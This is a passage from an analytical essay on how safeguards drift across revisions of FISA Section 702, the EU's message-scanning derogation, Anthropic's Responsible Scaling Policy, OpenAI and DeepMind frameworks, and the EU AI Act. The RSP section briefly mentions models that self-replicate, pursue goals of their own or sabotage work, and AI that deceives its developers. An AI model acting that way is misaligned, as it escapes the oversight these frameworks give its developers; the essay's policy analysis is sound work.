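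Two of the leading figures have switched positions on a warrant rule. Jordan campaigned for one and voted against the 2024 renewal, then led the House debate in 2026 for a renewal without one. "It ain't the same FISA," he said. Raskin supported the 2024 law without a warrant rule because he expected the Biden administration to carry out its reforms, but he insisted on one two years later. Each gave a reason based on experience, but the presidency had also changed hands between the two votes, and each was more willing to trust the agencies when his own party ran them. Neither seems to have lost sight of his old position through a series of small concessions.

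### The 2024 law against the earlier texts

The House's three-year bill never became law, so the 2024 text is still the latest version.

| Term | Compared with 2018 | Compared with 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| FBI queries about Americans | Stronger: approval, written reasons and audits | Stronger, for the same reasons |
| FBI searches for evidence of crime alone | Mixed: a ban with exceptions replaced a court order for reading some results | Stronger: the 2008 law did not restrict them |
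| NSA searches of content about Americans | Little changed | Weaker: the first court-approved rules barred them |
| "About" collection | Stronger: no longer allowed | Stronger, for the same reason |
| Companies that must assist | Weaker: a wider definition | Weaker, for the same reason |
| Permitted subjects | Weaker: drug trafficking added | Weaker, for the same reason |
| Warrant for queries | None in general | None |

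The written rules for the FBI have become much stricter since 2008, but the surveillance now covers more subjects and more companies. The safeguard most clearly lost since the first text is the bar on NSA searches, which the surveillance court removed between renewals.

Congress never enacted a general warrant rule, so the lack of one cannot count as drift, however strong the case for adopting it. If Congress now revives the 2024 text unchanged, the written safeguards will be as strong as they were before the lapse, though critics will have lost their best chance of a warrant rule. If it adopts the House's April terms, the safeguards will be slightly stronger.

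## The EU's temporary permission to scan private messages

The European Union's permission for email and messaging companies to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material expired on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament refused to renew it. Section 702, a US surveillance permission, lapsed ten weeks later. In July, more members of the Parliament voted to reject the EU permission than to keep it, but it became law anyway because a different voting rule applied.

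### A three-year exception

The ePrivacy Directive, an EU law from 2002, protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. At first it did not cover webmail and online messaging services, some of which searched users' messages for images of abuse. On 21 December 2020, a new legal definition brought these services under the directive, which has no provision for such searches. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/1232 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) then created a temporary exception, which took effect in August 2021. It allows companies to scan messages but does not require them to.

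To find known abuse images and videos, software converts each file into a digital signature, called a hash, and compares it with a database of signatures from verified abuse material. This method cannot detect uncatalogued images or grooming, in which an adult solicits a child. For those, companies use software that estimates from patterns whether something looks like abuse. The regulation mentions classifiers and artificial intelligence for analysing text, and requires companies to look for objective risk factors such as an age difference.

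The exception came with safeguards. An employee must confirm a suspected case of grooming or new material before the company reports it. Companies may keep the data for no more than 12 months and must publish their error rates every year. They may not scan audio, and software that scans text must not be able to work out what a conversation is about.

Lawmakers made the exception temporary because it restricted a fundamental right and departed from their recent decision to treat online messages like other communications. They gave themselves three years, until 3 August 2024, to agree on a permanent law. The European Commission proposed one in May 2022, and the Parliament was ready to negotiate in November 2023. The Council, which represents the national governments, was not ready until November 2025.

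The Commission therefore proposed a first extension of the exception on 30 November 2023, according to European Sources Online. The two institutions approved it the following April, moving the end date to 3 April 2026. Its preamble, reproduced by EU Monitor, says the extension was necessary "contrary to the co-legislators' expectation".

On 19 December 2025 the Commission proposed a second extension, to 3 April 2028. This left lawmakers little time to negotiate changes, with 15 weeks until the deadline compared with eight months for the first extension. *Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?* (2026), by the network EDRi, describes this as presumably a deliberate tactic to put lawmakers under time pressure. The Commission may also have been waiting for the Council's position on the permanent law, which came only in late November.

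### Parliament's two votes in March

On 11 March 2026 the Parliament voted by 458 to 103, with 63 abstentions, for a shorter and narrower extension. It would let companies search for known material until 3 August 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). They could look for new material or grooming only in response to a specific report, such as one from a user. They could not scan end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. According to the Parliament's later summary, its position also required judicial approval.

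The Council had endorsed the Commission's text unchanged. Its negotiators could be flexible on the end date but had firm instructions not to narrow the scope, so talks on 12 and 16 March failed, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). A spokesperson for Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, said most governments believed the Parliament's limits would make the measure ineffective.

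The proposal returned to the full Parliament on 26 March. The night before, four European commissioners wrote to all members urging them to adopt the Council's version. The European People's Party (EPP), the main centre-right group, proposed an amendment to the same effect. According to EDRi, a majority kept the narrower terms. The Parliament then rejected the extension altogether, by 311 votes to 228 with 92 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) reports.

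Many of those 311 members accepted some scanning. Two weeks earlier, 458 of the Parliament's 719 members had supported the narrower extension. At most 261 had not, so about 50 or more of the 311 must have switched from supporting a limited exception to opposing the extension. Some may have hoped for more talks, but with eight days left they risked having no exception at all.

### How the proposal came back

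The exception expired on 3 April and, unlike Section 702, had no court certifications to keep it going. Most people assumed the proposal was dead, according to EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026), whose title uses the critics' nickname for the exception.

On 18 June the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, told the EU's heads of government that it was time to seek agreement at a second reading. This meant that the Council would adopt its own text and send it to the Parliament, which had already rejected the proposal. In a note of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Council of the EU acknowledged that this would be "without precedent" in such circumstances. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2026) attributed Metsola's call to the Parliament itself, although its members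 had last voted the other way.

On 2 July the Council adopted its text, which copied the expired rules into a new regulation that would run until April 2028. Italy voted in favour, but in a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) it repeated its "strong opposition" to letting private companies carry out mass scanning. It also wanted to limit searches to known material, require independent oversight and exclude encrypted messages, none of which the text did. Italy said it was voting yes at Metsola's invitation, as an exceptional measure to keep enforcement going.

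### Why 314 votes lost to 276

At a first reading, the Parliament decides by a simple majority of the votes cast. At a second reading, the Council's text becomes law unless the Parliament rejects or amends it, either of which requires a majority of all 719 members, or 360 votes, regardless of how many are present.

On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject the Council's text, 276 voted against rejecting it, 17 abstained and 112 did not vote, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). The motion fell 46 votes short of the 360 it needed. It would have failed even if none of the 276 had voted, so being absent helped the Council's text as much as voting for it.

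| | 26 March | 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Extend the exception? | Reject the Council's text? |
| Votes on the side of the exception | 228 | 276 |
| Votes against the exception | 311 | 314 |
| Abstentions | 92 | 17 |
| Votes opponents needed | More than the other side | 360 |
| Result | The exception lapsed | The text survived |

The number of opponents barely changed, from 311 in March to 314 in July, but the voting rule did. In March the exception needed a majority of those voting to survive, whereas in July its opponents needed an absolute majority of 360 to stop it. The March opponents would have been 49 votes short under the July rule, and the July opponents would have won under the March rule. In the agenda-setter model, the Council no longer had to offer the Parliament a text that most voting members preferred to having no exception, and only had to keep the opposition below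 360 votes.

Preferences had shifted somewhat, though. The exception gained 48 votes while abstentions fell by 75, so three months without it may have persuaded some undecided members. That shift would not have saved the text under a simple majority rule.

EDRi also blames the timing. The EPP used an urgency procedure to bypass the responsible committee and put the vote on the agenda of the last session before the summer break, when many members are away. But about 88 members had missed the March vote too, so July had only about 24 more absences. If all 24 had come and voted to reject the text, the motion would still have been 22 short. The timing could have mattered more for the amendments, some of which came closer:

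- Scanning only specific suspects received 322 votes, with 255 against.
- A ban on searching for unknown material received 345, with 237 against.
- A ban on searching for grooming received 346, with 254 against, and was 14 votes short.

EDRi argues that the proposal would have failed again under the usual procedure. The first vote supports this. But after the Parliament added protection for encrypted messages, a second motion to reject the text received 276 votes in favour and 286 against, so it would have failed even under a simple majority rule. Some members evidently found the amended text acceptable, or at least better than nothing. However, the three amendments would also have passed under a simple majority rule, and members would then have been voting on a much narrower text.

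### What the Parliament won

The encryption amendments did pass the threshold. The new law does not apply to messages "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied". Because this wording includes messages that have yet to be encrypted, EDRi reads it as ruling out client-side scanning, in which a phone checks a photo before encrypting it.

The amendment may have little effect on current scanning, because the 2021 preamble had already stated that the regulation should not be read as weakening encryption, and companies cannot read end-to-end encrypted messages on their own servers. Its main value is in ruling out a method companies might have adopted later.

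The Council accepted the change on 23 July, with Hungary voting against and Belgium abstaining, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). If it had refused, the two institutions would have had to enter a formal conciliation procedure. In March, the Council's negotiators had ruled out any narrowing of the scope. France expressed "serious concern" about the exclusion but agreed to it so that companies could resume reporting suspected abuse. The governments, too, had been under pressure because no exception was in force.

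The new law, Regulation 2026/1881, took effect on 31 July 2026 and runs until 3 April 2028. It did not apply retroactively, so the gap lasted almost four months.

### The cost of a gap and the cost of permanence

Child-protection bodies and governments feared that fewer reports would mean fewer rescued children. On the day of the March rejection, Europol's director, Catherine de Bolle, expressed grave concern about investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. The Cypriot spokesperson had warned ten days earlier that the gap would make it harder to save victims and prosecute offenders. These predictions do not show how many cases the police missed. But the concern is reasonable, because a company that stops scanning will find less, and some of what it misses may show a child who is still being abused.

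The concern also supports having some exception, and the Parliament had offered one, so the dispute was over its scope. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, argues that limiting detection to individual suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the problem, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*. A search limited to suspects would miss offenders whom nobody has reported. The Parliament's limits on new material have a similar drawback, because images of recent abuse are less likely to be in a database.

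Privacy groups object that companies search everyone's messages, including those of people who aren't under suspicion. EDRi considers this disproportionate under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It also notes that the exception lifts only the ePrivacy rules, so companies still need a legal basis under general data protection law. EDRi reports that the German government has advised providers in Germany not to scan because that basis is unclear.

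More than 600 scientists objected in December 2026 that nobody can currently build a system that finds new material or grooming with an error rate below a few percent. Even at 1%, a scan of a billion innocent messages would wrongly flag ten million. The rule on human confirmation should keep most of these errors from reaching the police, but company employees would first have to look at private messages.

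Critics also doubt that the exception will ever end. The German news site netzpolitik.org reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that Ireland, which took over the Council's presidency in July, proposed in the autumn to make voluntary scanning permanent in an adapted form. A proposal leaked on 1 December would also drop the explicit protection of encrypted messages from voluntary scanning, according to a German Bar Association warning covered in netzpolitik.org's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. The Parliament could therefore lose the encryption exclusion it won in July when the permanent law is agreed. CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) notes that the Council, when it accepted the exclusion, said this did not bind it in the talks on the permanent law.

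The next round of talks is due on 8 December. The Parliament wants compulsory searches aimed at specific suspects in place of voluntary scanning of everyone. It is in a stronger position than in July, because the permanent law is still at first reading and needs a simple majority. But if the talks fail, the temporary exception continues until April 2028, so the governments that favour broad scanning can wait.

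### The 2026 law against the earlier texts

The comparison below uses the final wording, which is in the annex to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 15 July. This is a separate document from the June note, which has the same title.

| Term | Compared with the 2024 extension | Compared with 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted messages | Stronger: explicitly excluded | Stronger, for the same reason |
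| What companies may search for | Unchanged: known material, new material and grooming | Unchanged |
| Limit to suspects, or approval by a judge | None | None |
| Human confirmation and 12-month storage limit | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Company reports | Unchanged | Stronger: a standard form |
| End date | Weaker: two years later | Weaker: three years and eight months later |

The rules on scanning are slightly stricter than in 2021, but one safeguard, the time limit, has weakened. Lawmakers first allowed the exception for three years. By April 2028 it will have applied for about six years and four months, not counting the gap.

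## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and other company safety frameworks

An AI company can rewrite its safety framework alone, whereas each of the four data agreements needed another party to consent, or at least not to muster enough votes against it.

A safety framework is a set of conditional promises. The company names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree build a biological weapon, and lists the protections it will have ready when a model gains those capabilities. Some protections stop users from getting dangerous help, while others stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the company's restrictions.

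Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that eleven other companies have since followed. Some laws now require such frameworks.

### Who can change the policy

The newest text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), sets out how it can be amended. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, propose a change. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board's members. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. It does not have to give advance notice, and nobody outside the company can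 veto the change.

A revision is still a renegotiation of sorts, because employees, customers and governments act on what the company has promised, but they cannot refuse the new terms. In the agenda-setter model, the parliament's veto kept the agency from getting everything it wanted. Here the company both drafts and approves changes to its own promises, so only outside pressures restrain it, such as the risk of losing staff or public trust.

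If a company doesn't revise its safety framework, the old text stays in force. Keeping that text is a small burden while the company's models are far from the thresholds and a much larger one as they get close, so the timing of each revision is worth checking.

### Nine versions in under three years

| Version | Weakened | Strengthened | Reworded or reorganised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Tests every six months instead of three; autonomous replication no longer triggers stricter protections | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | "AI Safety Level" now refers to protections, not models |
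| 2.1 (March 2025) | No duty to define the next level in advance | A threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | More insiders excluded from the security standard | | |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Pause commitment dropped; stricter future security becomes a recommendation | Regular Risk Reports; a public roadmap of safety goals | |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | | | Research threshold clarified; freedom to pause stated |
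| 3.2 (April 2026) | | Trust can order outside reviews and must approve reviewers | |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | Threshold for novel weapons probably harder to reach | | Rules on reports between Risk Reports |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Research threshold narrowed; fewer staff see unredacted reports | Company must disclose each redaction | Several reviewers may split a report |

The changelog is the source of the descriptions but not of the sorting. Anthropic introduced the changes in version 2.0 as "key improvements" and called the change in version 2.2 a "minor revision".

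The first policy required a full round of tests every three months. Version 2.0 extended this to six months, or sooner if a model's effective compute, a measure of training scale that includes efficiency gains, had grown fourfold. The company argued that the shorter interval made teams put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. That is plausible, since good tests take time to build. But Anthropic (2026) also admits on its policy updates page that it had finished its latest round three days late, and such a short delay is a weak reason to double the interval.

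The same page lists three other shortfalls from the first year. Anthropic had replaced some test tasks without making the policy amendment that was arguably required. Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and one set was not designed to establish the promised sixfold safety margin. The company responded to the missing techniques by tracking such gaps, and to the late tests, the replaced tasks and the safety margin by changing the policy. It judged that all four shortfalls had posed minimal risk. That may well be right for the models of 2024, but the policy will give little protection later if the company changes it after failing to meet it.

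Autonomous replication means that a model can copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Version 1.0 required the third level of protections, called ASL-3, for a model that could do this. Version 2.0 turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original threshold while still working out the threats, and that such abilities did not warrant ASL-3 at the level it had first considered. This change looks more like a correction than the longer testing interval does, particularly because version 2.0 also added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI research.

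Anthropic had also promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below, so that it would not be writing the rules for a dangerous model while already holding one. It dropped this promise in version 2.1, on March 31, 2025, because dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its protections. Less than two months later it activated ASL-3, when the old promise would have required it to define the tests for the fourth level.

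Anthropic changed its treatment of insider threats even closer to the deadline. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service, from the threats it covered. On May 14, 2025, version 2.2 of the policy widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 for the first time.

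Anthropic argued that the biological danger at this level comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get one by defeating a model's safeguards than through one of the few employees able to steal it. This is a fair argument about biological danger, but the company cited no new evidence and relaxed the standard days before it had to meet it. Outsiders cannot tell whether it would have met the stricter version.

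### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic's 2023 text said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its protections fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The executive summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. This fully qualifies as a stated limit because the company named something it would not do.

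Version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026, removed that language. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said its biggest change was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. Williams and Freund note a dispute over whether the promise was only implied.

The rewrite also lowered what Anthropic promises on security. RAND, an American research institute, grades protection against the theft of model weights from 1 to 5, and Level 4 is meant to stop most operations by states. The old policy had a corresponding standard, ASL-4, for more capable models, though Anthropic never defined it clearly. In the new policy, Level 4 appears only among the recommendations for the whole industry.

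A third loss, the requirement to write an "affirmative case," attracted less attention. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished both the threshold and the requirement. Only a much higher threshold remained, for AI that would compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but it no longer had to write an affirmative case.

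The earlier revisions resemble the moving baseline, in which each small loss seems tolerable compared with the previous text. The end of the pause commitment does not fit that pattern, because Anthropic gave up its best-known promise in one step and published its reasons the same day.

### A lower starting point

The first version of Anthropic's policy already let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception. If a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own protections and would press the US government to act. Few readers noticed this clause because it was in a footnote.

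Williams and Freund argue that, besides dropping a promise, version 3.0 therefore weakened Anthropic's default protections. Anthropic previously started from strong protections and could lower them if competitors did less. It now starts from weaker ones and raises them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. The table applies both rules to future models that could greatly speed up AI research.

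| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| They lack equivalent protections | May lower its own | Follows its own plan |
| They all have strong protections | Keeps the full protections | Matches them, delaying development if necessary |
| None will soon have such a model | Keeps the full protections | Must make a strong case for safety, delaying if necessary, while the lead lasts |
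| Too little to judge | Keeps the full protections | Follows its own plan |

The last row matters most because Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies. The stricter duties begin only when it has "strong evidence" about its rivals' safety measures or "clear evidence" of its own lead, so uncertainty now favours the weaker protections, whereas it used to favour the stronger ones.

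Suppose two equally advanced companies adopt the same rule, and each can see little of what the other does. Under the old rule, both start with strong protections and have no grounds to relax them. Under the new rule, both start with weaker protections and lack the evidence that would oblige them to do more. The companies are equally willing to cooperate in both cases, so the starting point alone explains the difference. In practice, the old rule would have been less stable, because one openly careless company could have released all the others from their promises.

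Anthropic also promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. These protections include classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. If Anthropic can match a rival's better safeguard at similar or lower cost, it must make "a significant effort" to do so, though it need not delay a model for this.

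### Why Anthropic rewrote it

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do, so if one careful company stops development while the others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic says the company that stopped could also no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

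Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real. But every developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and if all of them do, none will pause. Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because of a conflict that might have come later, and the exception in the footnote would have applied to that conflict anyway.

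A second reason concerns honesty about risk. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold triggers burdensome protections or even a pause, the company has a motive not to declare it, and inconclusive test results make that easier. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in its announcement of version 3.0. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower studies did not show that the risk was high. One remedy is to reduce the burden that a declaration triggers. Another is to let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, which would not have required weaker promises.

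The company also argued that it could not keep its later promises alone. In 2023 it had left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping that governments would be coordinating protections by the time models reached them, but governments had moved slowly. Their slow progress is a new fact of the kind that can justify adaptation. The evidence on security is less persuasive, because Anthropic quoted RAND's judgement that security Level 5 is "currently not possible", but the standard it moved to the recommendations was Level 4.

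Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Openly abandoning a promise is better than weakening what it requires.

### Broken promise or honest correction?

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its word. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argued that the company had broken promises people relied on, and that this would make future agreements harder among companies and between companies and governments. In a follow-up subtitled *Dive Into The Details*, he described the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

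It is hard to measure how much people relied on the pause commitment, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offers some indirect evidence that they did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. The promise to pause probably contributed to that reputation. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than the footnote made it.

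Their first reaction was "rather negative", and they still expect that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They came to view the change more favourably mainly because they think the new Risk Reports and the roadmap of safety goals help make up for the loss, and because they prefer an honest policy to commitments that the company would not follow. They were also less worried than others about losing the promise, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would actually pause. They stress that existing protections stayed the same. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reporting duties, and they list promises that Anthropic could easily have kept or added, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

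They are right that the rewrite did not lower the written protections, but in practice ASL-3 had a large gap that neither they nor Anthropic knew about. The company's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) that the gap lasted from May 2025, the month ASL-3 began, until April 2026, and involved about 50,000 vetted contractors who rated the models' answers. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clear malicious use.

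Since version 2.0, the policy has allowed lighter safeguards for trusted users if the company controls their access and monitors what they do. But the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging, so the contractors' conversations apparently did not meet even the lighter standard.

### Risk Reports and outside review

Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to write a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the total risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explaining why it considers the benefits worth that risk. If Anthropic defends a decision largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, a requirement that had no equivalent in the old policy.

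The rewrite required outside review only when a report both covered a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the automated-research threshold, and omitted information that a reader would need to judge the company's conclusions. Version 3.2 let the Trust order a review of any Risk Report, in public or in private. The Trust must also approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. These changes improve accountability, although the company still only consults the Trust when it changes the policy itself.

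METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had access to confidential data when it reviewed the August report's section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, by July 15. Zinner explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

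A week before that date, version 3.4 had narrowed the threshold. It no longer counted a case in which AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would have been without them, but overall progress stayed constant or slowed. Anthropic said the threshold should capture the start of self-reinforcing acceleration, which such a case might never lead to. With the result so close to 2, small changes in the definition could decide the outcome.

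Despite the narrower wording, Anthropic soon told investors that it had met the threshold, in a securities filing on November 10, 2026. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The filing lends some support to the argument about perverse incentives, because the company made the declaration once the resulting requirements were lighter. But the lighter requirements are also the problem. Version 2.2 would have required security against theft by states for models that dramatically accelerated AI research. Version 3.4 requires ambitious security research, central records of AI development, alignment tests and reports on all of these, but it does not require Anthropic to reach Level 4 or stop.

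The declaration may not make outside review compulsory. That duty applies only if an individual model crosses the threshold, and Anthropic does not believe that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has done so.

Anthropic nevertheless slowed its development of new models. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees out of the teams that build its models, and that it will wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop the next. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

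A company can thus pause without having promised to, and version 3.1 had already said Anthropic could. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay weakens the claim that competition prevents a company from slowing down alone, at least for pauses of a few weeks. But Anthropic chose the delay's length and can decide when to end it, whereas the old commitment tied a pause to the state of the company's protections.

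Anthropic calls the safety goals in its roadmap public targets, not hard commitments, and promises only to "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious in response to missing them. Yet Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company reached one goal almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards and judged the system better at this than the outside participants it pays to do the same work.

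### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and both later added clauses about their rivals. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, sorted risks into four levels. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. The second version, from April 2025, kept two capability levels, "High" and "Critical", and required safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and began tracking AI self-improvement.

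The 2025 text allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. First, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall danger. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make the clause stricter than Anthropic's old footnote in some respects, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The clause applies the full requirements by default and lets OpenAI lower them because of a rival's conduct, a structure Anthropic abandoned in 2026.

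Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework moved in the same direction in stages. In the first version, of May 2024, the company aimed to test its models whenever effective compute had grown sixfold and after every three months of further fine-tuning. The second version, of February 2025, dropped these figures and called for regular testing. It also added recommended security levels and a warning about AI that deceives its developers, but presented some protections as recommendations for the industry, which the company might adopt only if others did. Version 3.0, of September 2025, added a category for harmful manipulation and the provision on risk relative to competitors' models. All three companies have expanded their frameworks to address new risks while making some protections depend on what their competitors do.

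In Zhu's count of changes, three quarters of the revisions to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them, which suggests that the pattern is general. The count also includes too many new commitments to dismiss, though it gives a new reporting duty the same weight as a lost promise to pause. Moving a commitment to another document may not weaken it, as long as the company keeps that document public and binding.

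### Version 3.4 against the earlier texts

Versions 3.1 to 3.4 changed much less than the rewrite did, so the comparison below uses version 2.2, the last text before it.

| Term | Compared with version 2.2 | Compared with version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause if protections fall behind | Weaker: required only in two situations that depend on rivals | Weaker, for the same reason |
| ASL-3 protections | Unchanged on paper | Mixed: now in use, but with more insiders excluded |
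| Security against theft by states | Weaker: a recommendation | Weaker, though the first text left the higher levels largely undefined |
| Regular assessment | Mixed: broader reports every three to six months, but no fixed compute trigger | Mixed: broader reports, but a longer maximum interval |
| Autonomous replication | No longer a separate checkpoint | Weaker: it no longer triggers ASL-3 |
| Defining the next level in advance | Not required in either | Weaker: a duty in 2023 |
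| Public reporting on risk | Stronger | Stronger |
| Outside review | Stronger: the Trust can order it | Stronger, for the same reason |

Anthropic now has to explain much more about the risks it takes, but it has promised less about which ones it will refuse.

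## AI laws amended before they apply: the EU AI Act and Colorado

Anthropic gave up its pause commitment before it ever had to pause. Legislators can likewise drop a law's requirements before they apply. A delayed start date gives companies time to prepare and officials time to write guidance, but it also gives opponents time to push for amendments before anyone has had to comply.

When a law is amended before it applies, the baseline is a set of promised safeguards that have never been in force. Legislators who weaken a rule already in use can check what burdens it imposed and what harm it prevented, and people who relied on it may object. A rule that has never applied has no such record, and few people notice when it is weakened because they never had its protection.

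### The EU's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. Its strictest duties are for "high-risk" systems. Stand-alone systems for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing were to comply from 2 August 2026. AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, had until 2 August 2027.

Under the Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must manage the software's risks, check the training data for bias, keep technical documentation and let a person oversee the results. Before selling the software, the company must also confirm that the software meets these requirements and register it in an EU database.

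In July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives of European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on some of the Act's obligations, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier refused the next day, saying "There is no grace period. There is no pause," according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). He explained that the deadlines were set in law. The Commission therefore could not suspend them alone, but it could still propose an amendment.

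By September the Commission's position was narrower. Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025) reports that Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told members of the Parliament that an "overall moratorium" was not under consideration. On 19 November the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk duties. The proposal was consistent with Volman's wording, but in making it the Commission abandoned the limit Regnier had stated less than five months earlier.

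### Three texts compared

The second column below describes the 2024 Act. The third comes from the European Commission's proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), and the fourth from the regulation adopted by the European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744.

| Term | 2024 Act | Proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
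| Start for high-risk AI in products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after that confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Registration of systems that providers judge exempt | Required | Abolished | Required, with less information |
| AI literacy of staff | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Governments and the Commission encourage it | Companies must support it, without guaranteeing a level |
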